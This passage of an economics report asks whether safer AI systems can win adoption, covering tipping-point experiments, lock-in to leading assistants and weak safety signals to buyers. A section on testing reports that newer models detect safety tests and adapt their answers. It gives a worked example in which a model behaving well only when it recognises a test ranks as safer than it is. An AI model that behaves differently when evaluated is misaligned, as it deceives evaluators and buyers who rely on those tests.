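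The theory of global games, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme began in 1993, gives a reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome. Suppose nobody knows *q* exactly and each user has a slightly different private estimate. With *n* = 10, *k* = 2 and no interoperability, anyone whose estimate is above 12 will switch even if nobody else does. A user whose estimate is 11.9 needs only one other user in 200 to switch. She expects about half of the others to have higher estimates than hers, some of them above 12, so she switches too. Someone at 11.8 can then count on users at 11.9 to switch, and the same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates.

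A similar argument starts from users with estimates below −8, who would stay even if everyone else left, and works upwards. The two arguments meet at 2, where *q* equals *k* and a user who expects an even split is indifferent. If users' private estimates are accurate enough but still slightly uncertain, nearly everyone switches when *q* is clearly above 2 and nearly everyone stays when it is clearly below, so self-fulfilling beliefs no longer decide the outcome.

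This result applies best to people who choose at the same time with no history to go by, as when a new kind of product appears. Like the argument about ten firms switching in turn, it needs a long chain of reasoning. Where one standard already dominates, everyone can see that hardly anybody switched last year, which is a much simpler basis for predicting what others will do next.

### Starting with a cluster

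Users also care more about some people's choices than others'. Imagine 1,000 firms in a ring, each of which exchanges data only with the firms on either side. Two neighbouring firms adopt a safer standard. The next firm along has one adopter among its two partners, or 50%. If the critical mass is 40%, that firm switches, then its neighbour does, and eventually all 1,000 have switched. If every firm exchanged data with every other, it would take about 400 early adopters instead of two. If the critical mass in the ring is 55%, no other firm switches after the first two.

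In real networks, some groups deal mostly with their own members, which can make it easier for a safer standard to take hold there but harder for it to spread. A group of hospitals that mostly share records with one another could switch with few early adopters, but an insurer that does only a tenth of its business with those hospitals would have little reason to follow.

In *The partial adoption trap*, Ercole (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI in health care. For example, a doctor can use software that writes up consultations just to save time on notes, or can reorganise appointments around it. Reorganising is worthwhile only if enough colleagues do it too, because the booking system and support staff otherwise still follow the old pattern. In Ercole's model, a clinic that starts below its tipping point drifts towards a state where everybody has the software but nobody has reorganised.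 Ercole recommends concentrating support on a few places and on whole teams.

Ercole's model has not been tested against data, but it offers a useful reason not to count partial adopters as full ones. It counts each partial adopter as a fraction of a full one. If that fraction is a fifth, a clinic where 10% of doctors have adopted fully and 60% partially has an effective adoption rate of only 22%. Safety standards have the same problem when a company installs a monitoring tool but ignores its alerts.

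### Committed minorities in the laboratory

The best-known experimental figure for critical mass, 25%, comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partners' choices, yet every group soon settled on one name.

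The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, confederates made up at most 21% of the players, and the new name didn't catch on. On average, only 6% of the ordinary players were using it at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and most of the ordinary players adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

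Neither name was better than the other, so the formula gives a critical mass of 50%. A quarter could be enough because the confederates never gave up, whereas everyone else went by recent experience. In the researchers' model, players remember about 12 encounters and use the name that would have worked best in them. If confederates are 15% of the group, the chance that a given player has met the new name in more than half of the last 12 encounters is about 1 in 1,500. If they are 25%, it is about 1 in 70. Players who have met the new name that often switch to it, which makes others more likely to switch too.

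The 25% is therefore a share of people who will use the new convention whatever happens, while *x\** is the share currently using it, committed or not. A company advertising a safer AI product should not compare its number of trial users with Centola's figure, since many of them would leave after a bad month. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value, and in their model it falls if people have shorter memories.

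### Changes that everyone wants

Centola's players had no reason to prefer the new name. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied groups that would gain from a change. They divided 1,020 students into 54 "societies", most of them with 20 members, who repeatedly met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. In each period, some players' preferences changed, until everyone earned more from green. When paired players chose different colours, both paid a penalty, which was larger for the player whose colour was less popular.

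If *b* is the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and *p* is the largest possible penalty, the share at which everyone should follow is

0.5 − 0.5 × *b* / *p*

This is the formula for *x\** with *b* in place of *q* − *k* and *p* in place of *n*(1 − *c*), so the experiment is a fairly direct test of the formula. Each row of the table covers six societies.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed to green |
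|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 |
| Prize for early movers | 43% | 3 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 |

Nobody planted confederates, so the players had to reach the threshold on their own. The researchers' model predicted that they would reach a threshold below about 35% but rarely a higher one. This prediction was right for 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows. The experiment tested no fixed thresholds between 30% and 43%, so it shows only roughly where success turns into failure.

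This is because going first means accepting a loss now, which players may do if they think their example will bring the change forward. In the model, a player is willing to lead at a 30% threshold if they expect to speed up the change by one and a half rounds. At a 43% threshold, they must expect to speed it up by about six rounds, and few people expect to have that much influence. If businesses behaved like these students, the market in the first table with a critical mass of 40% would probably keep its current standard, and the one with 25% would probably switch without help.

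The baseline result also shows that a risk-dominant option can fail to win adoption. All six societies stayed with blue, even though the rules told everybody how preferences would change and, after the change, green was the better choice for anyone who expected an even split. The share choosing green never exceeded 20%, according to *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a VoxEU article by the same researchers.

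A poll or public information changed expectations without changing the payoffs, and nine of twelve societies switched. (The VoxEU article, which summarises the later published version, gives ten of twelve.) But when players learned faster what others were choosing, rather than what they preferred, they made fewer attempts to lead, because they saw sooner that most people were still choosing blue. This suggests that publishing evidence that most users would like to switch could help a safer standard, while publishing a low adoption figure could harm it.

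The prize for early movers produced leaders in every society, but only half of the societies changed. Andreoni and colleagues explain that such a prize doesn't encourage the slightly less willing people who have to move next, which is the same gap Granovetter described. Most leaders would also have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even in societies that did change.

The players who could set the penalty themselves made matters worse. At first, those who still preferred blue set high penalties. Later, players who preferred green did the same, apparently to avoid the cost of a period in which both colours were in use. Companies that would welcome a safer standard could behave similarly by refusing to support two standards at once.

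### Conventions among AI agents

AI agents may eventually choose some standards themselves, such as the format for exchanging messages. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) adapted Centola's experiment to language models. Each population had 24 or 48 copies of one model. The agents met in pairs, and each chose a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent was given the results of its last few encounters but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group.

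The populations settled on a shared letter, as people had settled on a name. The researchers then added committed agents, which always chose another letter. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was established. In one model's populations, agents abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents.

This happened because the agents did not treat the two letters alike. When tested alone, with no history, they chose each letter about equally often. But after a few encounters, the same pattern of successes and failures made them favour one letter over the other. In the formula, that letter had a small advantage in *q* that no test of a single agent would have revealed.

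Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found equally lopsided thresholds with other models. In one case, a committed minority of 3% could move a large population from one convention to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. They also found that changing in two steps, through an intermediate convention, can require fewer committed agents in total than changing directly. This was true of fewer than one in ten of the possible two-step routes.

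A partly safer standard might sometimes be a step towards a fully safer one, though people could also stay with the partly safer one. The exact thresholds are unlikely to hold for current AI systems, because these experiments used older or fairly small models and conventions that were equally good. But the experiments suggest that the critical mass for a protocol could depend on which models the agents run on, as well as on the protocol's merits.

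### Why 25% is not a target

Other estimates vary just as widely. Flint and colleagues cite theoretical models with thresholds between 10% and 40%, studies of women in leadership positions that suggest 30% to 40%, and cases of linguistic, political and social change in which 0.3% was enough. *Social tipping dynamics for stabilizing Earth's climate by 2050* cites technologies and business practices that took off after reaching 17% to 20% of a market or population. These figures do not necessarily contradict one another, because some are for committed activists and others are for all users, and the benefits, drawbacks and networks differ from one setting to another.

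Some AI markets may have no critical mass. An assistant's network effect, for example, may be weak. With *k* = 2 and *n* = 1, a user with *q* = 4 switches whatever others do, and a user with *q* = 1 never switches. A safer assistant would then have to win customers one at a time on its own merits, and recruiting a quarter of the market would not help bring in the rest. The network effect is much stronger for a protocol that is useless unless both sides support it.

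Like Hossain and Morgan's markets, the main experiments left out the cost of switching, which probably makes change look easier than it is. *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, by Ballard and Boosey, included one. Two players on incompatible platforms could succeed only if exactly one of them switched, and whoever switched had to pay. In the version where compatible platforms always worked, players who knew their platforms were incompatible became less willing to switch as the cost rose, since each preferred that the other pay.

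Adopters of AI standards also differ in influence. In the laboratory every player counts equally, but a cloud company that makes a safer protocol its default can bring thousands of customers with it. A quarter of all firms might account for a tiny part of the traffic between AI agents, or most of it. If four frontier developers are choosing safety practices, 25% is a single company, which may have no influence on the others.

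Nobody in these experiments owned the established convention, but a dominant AI system belongs to a company that can cut its price, make leaving harder or copy the safer product's best features. Any of these would change *q*, *k* or *c* while the challenger was still recruiting early adopters, and so change the critical mass it needed.

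## How strongly are users and businesses tied to the leading AI systems?

A safer AI assistant does not need a critical mass of users if only switching costs, not network effects, tie people to their current assistant. The leading assistants are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and people may have several reasons to stay with the one they use.

Users' tie to an AI system is a network effect if one more stranger joining gives them another reason to stay, and only a switching cost if it makes no difference to them.

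| Possible tie | Type |
|---|---|
| Learning from users' data | Network effect, if the data improve the system for everyone |
| Tools that other companies build for one provider | Indirect network effect |
| A firm's own software built around one model | Switching cost |
| Stored memory and chat history | Switching cost |
| Habits of users and staff | Switching cost |
| Default placement on phones and in office software | Small switching cost |
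| Long contracts | Switching cost until the contract ends |

### Learning from users, and outside tools

An assistant with more users has more conversations to learn from. If those conversations made it much better, it would attract still more users, and a safer newcomer would struggle to catch up.

So far this effect looks weak. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people in online technology communities about the assistants they used. Claude scored 3.80 out of 5 for satisfaction, while ChatGPT and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek each scored 3.78, although ChatGPT had far more users than the other two. Each score is based on only 40 to 139 ratings, and people who dislike an assistant tend to stop using it, which keeps all the scores fairly high.

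Changes in which company leads are better evidence of how much user data helps. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Anthropic, Google and xAI (the maker of Grok) each had the largest share of use there at some point in 2025, even though OpenAI had by far the most consumers to learn from. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and many firms buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft instead. Even so, the leader would probably change less often if user data gave a large advantage.

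Outside tools don't favour one provider much either. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that people used a mix of models in both Cline and Roo Code, two popular programming apps. Claude was the most popular and Gemini a strong second. A new model can therefore reach these apps' users without anyone building a new app.

The network effect *n* in the earlier formula for critical mass is therefore probably small for assistants, though it could be larger in some businesses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI will make it cheap to move data and rebuild connections between programs, leaving two durable ties. One is a history of interactions that trains a better model and that the customer cannot export. The other is business partners' refusal to move.

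### Memory, habits and defaults

AI assistants increasingly remember earlier conversations. *The Memory Wars* (2025) calls this the most powerful form of lock-in yet created. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving could be hard because users have to teach a new assistant their preferences from scratch, and those who confided in the old one may also feel a personal loss. These arguments are theoretical, and switching would be easier if people could take their histories with them, which a law might require.

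Surveys suggest that the ties are moderate. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American users in June 2026 why they used their main assistant. Habit mattered least to people who mainly used Claude, but even they rated it 3.3 out of 5. Switching costs mattered least to Gemini's users, who rated them 2.9.

Awan and colleagues found that ChatGPT users who had started with it rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had tried another assistant first rated it 2.82. Habit could explain the gap, but so could differences between the two groups. People who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had often left before the survey, and people who came from another assistant may be harder to please.

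In the same survey, 69 paying ChatGPT users said what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Of these, 44% would keep their plan, 20% would move to a competitor, and the rest would downgrade or stop using AI tools. People do not always act as they say they will in surveys, but these answers do not suggest that most customers feel trapped.

Default placement helps an assistant get its first users. Google builds Gemini into Android phones, Gmail and Docs. According to Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market* (2026), 81% of Gemini's users are on Android, compared with 70% of ChatGPT's. But in early 2026 Gemini was also the second most downloaded assistant on iPhones, where Google has no such advantage.

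Microsoft's Copilot, which comes with the company's office software, is a clearer example of the limits of defaults. In Zou's survey, 35% of people had used Copilot in the past month, but only 4% made it their main assistant. Employers or schools covered most of its paid plans. When people choose for themselves, they often choose another assistant. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the consumer Copilot app lost 60% of its daily US users in the first months of 2026.

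### Using several assistants

Switching costs are less of an obstacle when people can use a safer assistant alongside their old one. Using several competing systems at once is called multi-homing, and estimates of how common it is vary widely.

In February, Nolan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that one in five AI users uses several apps, according to Apptopia, which tracks phone app use. Little had changed by the autumn, when more than 80% of users actively used just one chatbot, according to Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*. In Zou's survey, four in five people had tried a second assistant, and 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. Among the technology enthusiasts in Awan and colleagues' survey, 82% had used at least two in the past six months.

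The 82% includes people who only tried a second assistant, and enthusiasts try more products than most. App data probably miss people who use one assistant on their phone and another on a work computer. Zou's 43% is the best guide to real reliance, though people who join online survey panels may also try more products than average.

Multi-homing, or using more than one assistant, makes a safer assistant easier to try but less effective at protecting the public, because someone can use a careful assistant for work and turn to a laxer one for requests the first refuses. Grok seems to attract some of these users. The 26 Grok users who answered Awan and colleagues' question about why they chose it rated its content policy as the most important reason.

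### Software developers

Developers' programs send requests to models and receive answers through an interface. OpenRouter offers the same interface for every model, so switching between them takes little technical work. Developers adopt good new models quickly, and Fradkin found that use usually jumped on release and settled within a few weeks. None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February, and together they made up about 60% of its use.

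Developers replaced models quickly, but much of this turnover was between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival companies' models barely changed.

Fradkin notes that developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost $3 per million tokens (pieces of words) against Gemini's $1.25 and scored 60% on a coding test against Gemini's 73%. Part of the explanation is that Google at first limited how much developers could use the new Gemini. Fradkin suggests that Claude may also have had strengths the test did not measure, a stronger brand, or a better fit with particular coding tools. Loyalty to a brand or a tool would hold back a safer rival, but a preference based on real differences in quality would not be lock-in.

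Demirer and colleagues provide a cleaner test with open models, which many companies can host. Customers can buy the same model from several hosts through OpenRouter. When a host raised its price by 10%, its use fell by only about 11%. If customers simply chose the cheapest host, nearly all of them would leave after even a small price rise. Some hosts are faster or more reliable, which explains part of this loyalty, but a small advantage does not win every customer even when switching is easy.

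Developers who buy directly from one company are probably more attached to it than OpenRouter's customers, who have chosen a service that makes switching simple. A developer who switches has to test whether the new model works with the instructions written for the old one. But this work is no harder when other developers stay with the old model, so a safer model that performs the task well can win developers individually.

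### Large firms

Large firms have more to rebuild if they switch. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has become part of the systems that firms use to test and release software. In PitchBook's view, a lead on performance tests lasts six to twelve months, but the difficulty of switching lasts longer. This is plausible, but it is an analyst's judgement rather than a measurement. Switching should also get easier as AI agents learn to do more of the migration work.

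Firms increasingly try more than one model. Demirer and colleagues found that, among firms buying through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, the share using several models in the same month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most firms using several models put more than 90% of their use through one, which looks more like experimentation than a lasting division of work.

The figures are weak evidence of loyalty to suppliers. OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm with two models often had only one supplier. But a firm that used OpenAI's models through Azure and bought Claude from Amazon would have appeared to use only OpenAI's.

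Many of Anthropic's customers are not tied to it by long-term contracts and could reduce or cancel their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that customers who paid by usage provided about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion revenue in 2025.

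Reuters also reports that 47% of the company's 2025 sales went through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. These services also sell other companies' models, so a firm may find it easier to switch models than to switch cloud suppliers. A safer model that the main clouds do not offer would be at a disadvantage.

OpenAI's early lead did not keep business customers away from its rivals. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the financial software company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Some of these firms will have added Claude without dropping ChatGPT. Axios also quotes a technology executive who calls the risk of firms moving to cheaper models "existential" for AI companies. If firms can leave to save money, a safer supplier could gain or lose customers depending on its price.

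### From ChatGPT to Claude

In early 2026, a political dispute gave consumers a sudden reason to leave ChatGPT. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. On Friday 27 February, the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude and declared it a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

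The next day, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295%, according to figures from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower cited in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* reports that Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States that Saturday and led downloads across all phones by Monday 2 March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the timing of the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

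A 295% rise means almost four times as many uninstalls as before, but not necessarily many people. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time. Boycott organisers claimed that 1.5 million people had pledged to delete the app by 5 March, or about one for every 600 weekly users.

The reaction lasted into the second week of March, when uninstalls were still 202% above their usual level, according to Mint's *AI app market shift?* (2026). The next table uses Sensor Tower's figures from 25 countries, published in Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* (2026). Gemini's December share is calculated from the other figures.

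| | Monthly users, December 2025 | Monthly users, May 2026 | Share, December 2025 | Share, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | 1.05 billion | 1.11 billion | 52.8% | 46.4% |
| **Gemini** | 533 million | 662 million | about 27% | 27.7% |
| **Claude** | 60 million | 245 million | 3% | 10.3% |

Claude quadrupled its users, but ChatGPT gained users too. ChatGPT's share could still fall because these shares add up to about 100%, so a person who uses two assistants is counted twice. If a ChatGPT user starts using Claude as well, ChatGPT's share falls even though it hasn't lost that user.

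Apptopia found that 65.8% of Claude's US mobile users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January, and concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile customers. That conclusion is a little too strong. Claude had grown so much that the number of its users who didn't use ChatGPT had also risen sharply, and some of them may have abandoned ChatGPT. ChatGPT's daily US mobile users had also fallen by 12% since the start of the year. According to Big Technology, people who downloaded Claude but kept ChatGPT spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the following month.

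Claude kept much of what it had gained. Its monthly US downloads rose from about 670,000 in January to 7.42 million in March, then fell to 3.26 million in September, still nearly five times the January figure. Big Technology reports that Claude's share of daily users of AI apps rose from 1.4% in January to 14.9% in September, while ChatGPT's fell from 41.8% to 30.7%.

The dispute almost certainly caused the jump on the last weekend of February, but how much it contributed to the growth that followed is less clear. ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites had already fallen from 87% to 68% during 2025, mostly to Gemini's benefit, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in*. An analyst at Sensor Tower, quoted by Business Standard, attributed Claude's growth more to demand from professionals, researchers and developers than to any single event.

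The episode is also weak evidence that people will switch to a safer assistant. The dispute was about how the military could use AI, so ordinary users learned nothing new from it about whether Claude was less likely than ChatGPT to give dangerous advice or leak their data. Even the two companies' military limits may not have differed much. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that the Pentagon agreed to restrictions for OpenAI similar to those Anthropic had wanted. Some people who left ChatGPT also objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting President Trump.

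The products were also changing at the time. Anthropic had recently released several that businesses adopted quickly. OpenAI had begun testing ads in ChatGPT that February, while Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of them. This difference alone could have led some customers to switch, since the people in Zou's survey valued avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 a month. Still, the episode shows that millions of people can start using another assistant within weeks once they have a reason to, without waiting for their friends or colleagues to do the same.

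### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic, which presents itself as a company that puts safety first, increased its revenue from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then.

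A reputation for safety is therefore compatible with commercial success. But Anthropic's growth is much better evidence that a capable supplier can win than that a safer one can. Claude is the main assistant for only 7% of the people in Zou's survey, but it handles 33% of respondents' coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%. In Awan and colleagues' survey, Claude's score for technical work was the highest any assistant received for any kind of task. Businesses pay most readily for this work, whatever they think about safety. Sales also can't prove that Claude is safer, since customers may be responding to marketing.

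Trust may have helped. Among people in Zou's survey who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% trusted Claude more. But while 76% of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, only 41% of non-users who knew of it did. Either using Claude makes people trust it, or people who already trust it are more likely to use it. If the first is right, trust helps keep customers more than it brings them in.

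The third quarter of 2026 was a rough test of how strongly customers were tied to Claude. Anthropic's revenue reached about $17 billion, but its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed to less than 50%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when Claude had become less competitive in practical quality. Users disliked several of Anthropic's new models, while OpenAI's new Astra model impressed them. Seasonal changes in demand may also have contributed. But if customers had been buying Claude mainly for its safety, better models from a rival should have mattered less.

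## Can buyers tell which AI system is safer, and will they pay for it?

Customers may have given little thought to Claude's safety because they had no good way to judge it. Dangerous failures are too rare for most buyers to see, and this can ruin the market for safer systems even when every buyer wants one.

### Paying for average safety

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) studied markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His main example was used cars. Buyers who cannot recognise a bad car, or "lemon", will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale.

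Suppose a safer AI agent is worth 100 a month to a business and a less safe one is worth 60 because it causes more accidents. The safer agent costs its supplier 70 a month and the other costs 40, so safety adds 30 to the cost. Businesses pay whatever they expect an agent to be worth. If they can tell the two apart, the supplier of the safer agent makes a monthly profit of 30 per customer, while the other supplier makes 20.

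If buyers cannot tell the agents apart, and half the agents on sale are safer, they pay 80 for either. The safer supplier now earns 10 and the less safe one 40. Any supplier can gain by cutting safety, and the price falls as more do. Once fewer than a quarter of agents are safer, the price drops below 70 and the remaining safer suppliers lose money on every sale. Eventually only the less safe agent is left, selling for 60.

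Experience protects buyers from frequent failures but not from rare ones. A travel agency, for example, will soon notice if a chatbot gets one booking in fifty wrong.

### What makes a signal credible

A safer supplier can avoid this problem if it can prove its quality. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that a signal can separate good sellers from bad ones if it is harder or more expensive for the bad ones to send.

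In the example, a less safe supplier that passes for a safer one can charge 100 instead of 60, so it would pay up to 40 to do so. A safer supplier that buyers recognise earns 30, compared with 20 if it abandons safety, so it will pay at most 10 to be recognised. A signal therefore works if it costs the safer supplier less than 10 and the less safe one more than 40.

Buyers can't tell from advertising alone which AI system is safer. In September 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That may be true, but a company with weak safeguards could say the same at no extra cost. Warnings about AI's dangers are also weak evidence of safety, because experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*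 (2026) think such warnings may also help the companies win political influence and attract investors.

A demanding test is a better signal of safety, because a less safe system would have to improve to pass it. A promise to pay for accidents is also a better signal, because it costs the most for the supplier that has the most accidents.

### The signals on offer

Buyers can consult several kinds of evidence. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model and the tests they ran on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insuring them.

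| Signal | What it measures | Who pays | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System card** | Results of tests the developer chose | The developer | Unflattering tests that the developer left out |
| **Independent test** | One model's behaviour on set tasks | A government, a nonprofit or the developer | Failures outside those tasks |
| **AI Safety Index** | Company practices and some test results | The Future of Life Institute | Practices that companies keep secret |
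| **ISO/IEC 42001 certificate** | An organisation's procedures for managing AI | The organisation | Whether its AI behaves safely |
| **AIUC-1 certificate** | An agent's behaviour in tests and its maker's controls | The agent's maker | How carefully another company developed the underlying model |

System cards would be more useful if developers ran the same safety tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares what the developers of seven well-known models reported on nine capability tests and nine tests of safety and responsibility. The developers gave results for 36 of the 63 possible pairings of model and capability test, but only 5 of the 63 for safety and responsibility. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the safety and responsibility tests.

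Stanford HAI points out that the empty entries do not prove that developers skipped safety testing. Developers run many tests of their own but rarely publish results that outsiders can compare. It is therefore much easier for a buyer to find out which model is better at mathematics than which is better at refusing dangerous requests. Companies also disclose less about their models in general than they did in 2024. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

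Independent tests prevent developers from choosing how their own models are evaluated, but the results still depend on what is tested. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in ordinary use, but every model did worse when testers deliberately tried to get around its safeguards. A company whose staff use an assistant internally may care mostly about the ratings for ordinary use, while a company that opens a chatbot to the public needs to know how well the safeguards hold up against deliberate attempts to get around them.

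Models can also recognise that they are being tested. The Decoder, in a report listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, wrote that OpenAI said its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes more signs of this awareness than earlier models showed.

Safety tests can rank two models in the wrong order if one of them recognises when it is being tested. Suppose model A misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured failure rate is 0.1%. Model B misbehaves in 0.5% of real tasks and never recognises a test, so its measured rate is 0.5%. B looks five times as dangerous as A when it is actually half as dangerous. Test recognition also makes the test a worse signal in Spence's sense, because a less safe model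 can pass without becoming safer.

### Grading the companies

The July 2026 AI Safety Index covers more than tests. Seven experts judged companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, whistleblower protection and openness. The table shows the overall grades and two of the six areas. "Current harms" includes safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

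| Company | Overall (A+ = 4.3) | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C (2.01) | C | D |
| **Meta** | D+ (1.32) | D− | F |
| **Z.ai** | D− (0.88) | C− | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D− (0.87) | C− | F |
| **xAI** | F (0.65) | F | F |
| **DeepSeek** | F (0.47) | D− | F |
| **Mistral** | F (0.33) | F | F |

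The overall grade can mislead a business choosing a supplier. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall but below both on current harms, which are closer to what most customers will experience. The grades also don't predict every kind of error. On a test of factual reliability cited by Stanford HAI, a version of xAI's Grok had the lowest rate of false answers among 26 models, at 22%, compared with 92% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

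The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are true. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Grades can therefore be too low for a secretive company with good practices and too high for a company that describes its practices well. The reviewers each decided how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether they agreed that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which makes open models that users can download and modify, objected that the framework does not suit its approach.

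The Future of Life Institute (2026) hopes the index will create "reputational pressure" by making companies easier to compare. The results so far are mixed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, though new laws in the United States and Europe were also pushing companies to publish more. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, did not return the survey. A company that expects a bad grade may stop cooperating.

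### Certificates

Certificates target business customers more directly. In Stanford HAI and McKinsey's survey of business leaders, 36% said ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their responsible AI practices. But auditors for this standard check whether an organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and followed its own procedures. A company could do all of that and still sell a model that gives dangerous advice. The paperwork also probably costs a careless company little more than a careful one, which makes the certificate a weak signal of product safety.

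AIUC-1 comes closer to what a buyer wants to know, because certification involves trying to make the agent fail. But as with most certificates, the seller pays, so an auditor who fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a better reason to be strict.

### Will buyers pay?

People seem willing to pay to avoid harm to themselves. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could use a personalised AI service that might leak their data, and could bid for a label guaranteeing no leak. The average bid was close to the financially optimal amount. People who used the personalised service bid more than that, although theory predicted they would value the label less than people who avoided the service.

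The label guaranteed that there was no risk, which no real certificate can do. The researchers suggest that this guarantee may be why people bid more than in some earlier studies. A buyer should pay less for a certificate that only makes a leak somewhat less likely, and even less if the auditor might be wrong.

People who trust AI more are also more likely to be willing to pay for it at all. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents for everyday life and work, each one-unit increase in trust in AI multiplied the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee by 1.52. If half of one group would pay, about 60% of an otherwise similar group with one unit more trust would. But among people who would pay something, those with more trust did not offer significantly more. The amounts were small, with medians from $2 a month for help with mental health to $8.99 for help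 at work.

The survey measured trust in AI generally, so it cannot show how people would respond to a safer product. If the same pattern held for individual products, a safer supplier would gain customers but could not charge each one more. It could recover a fixed safety cost, such as testing before release, by spreading it over more sales. A safety measure that made every answer more expensive would be harder to pay for.

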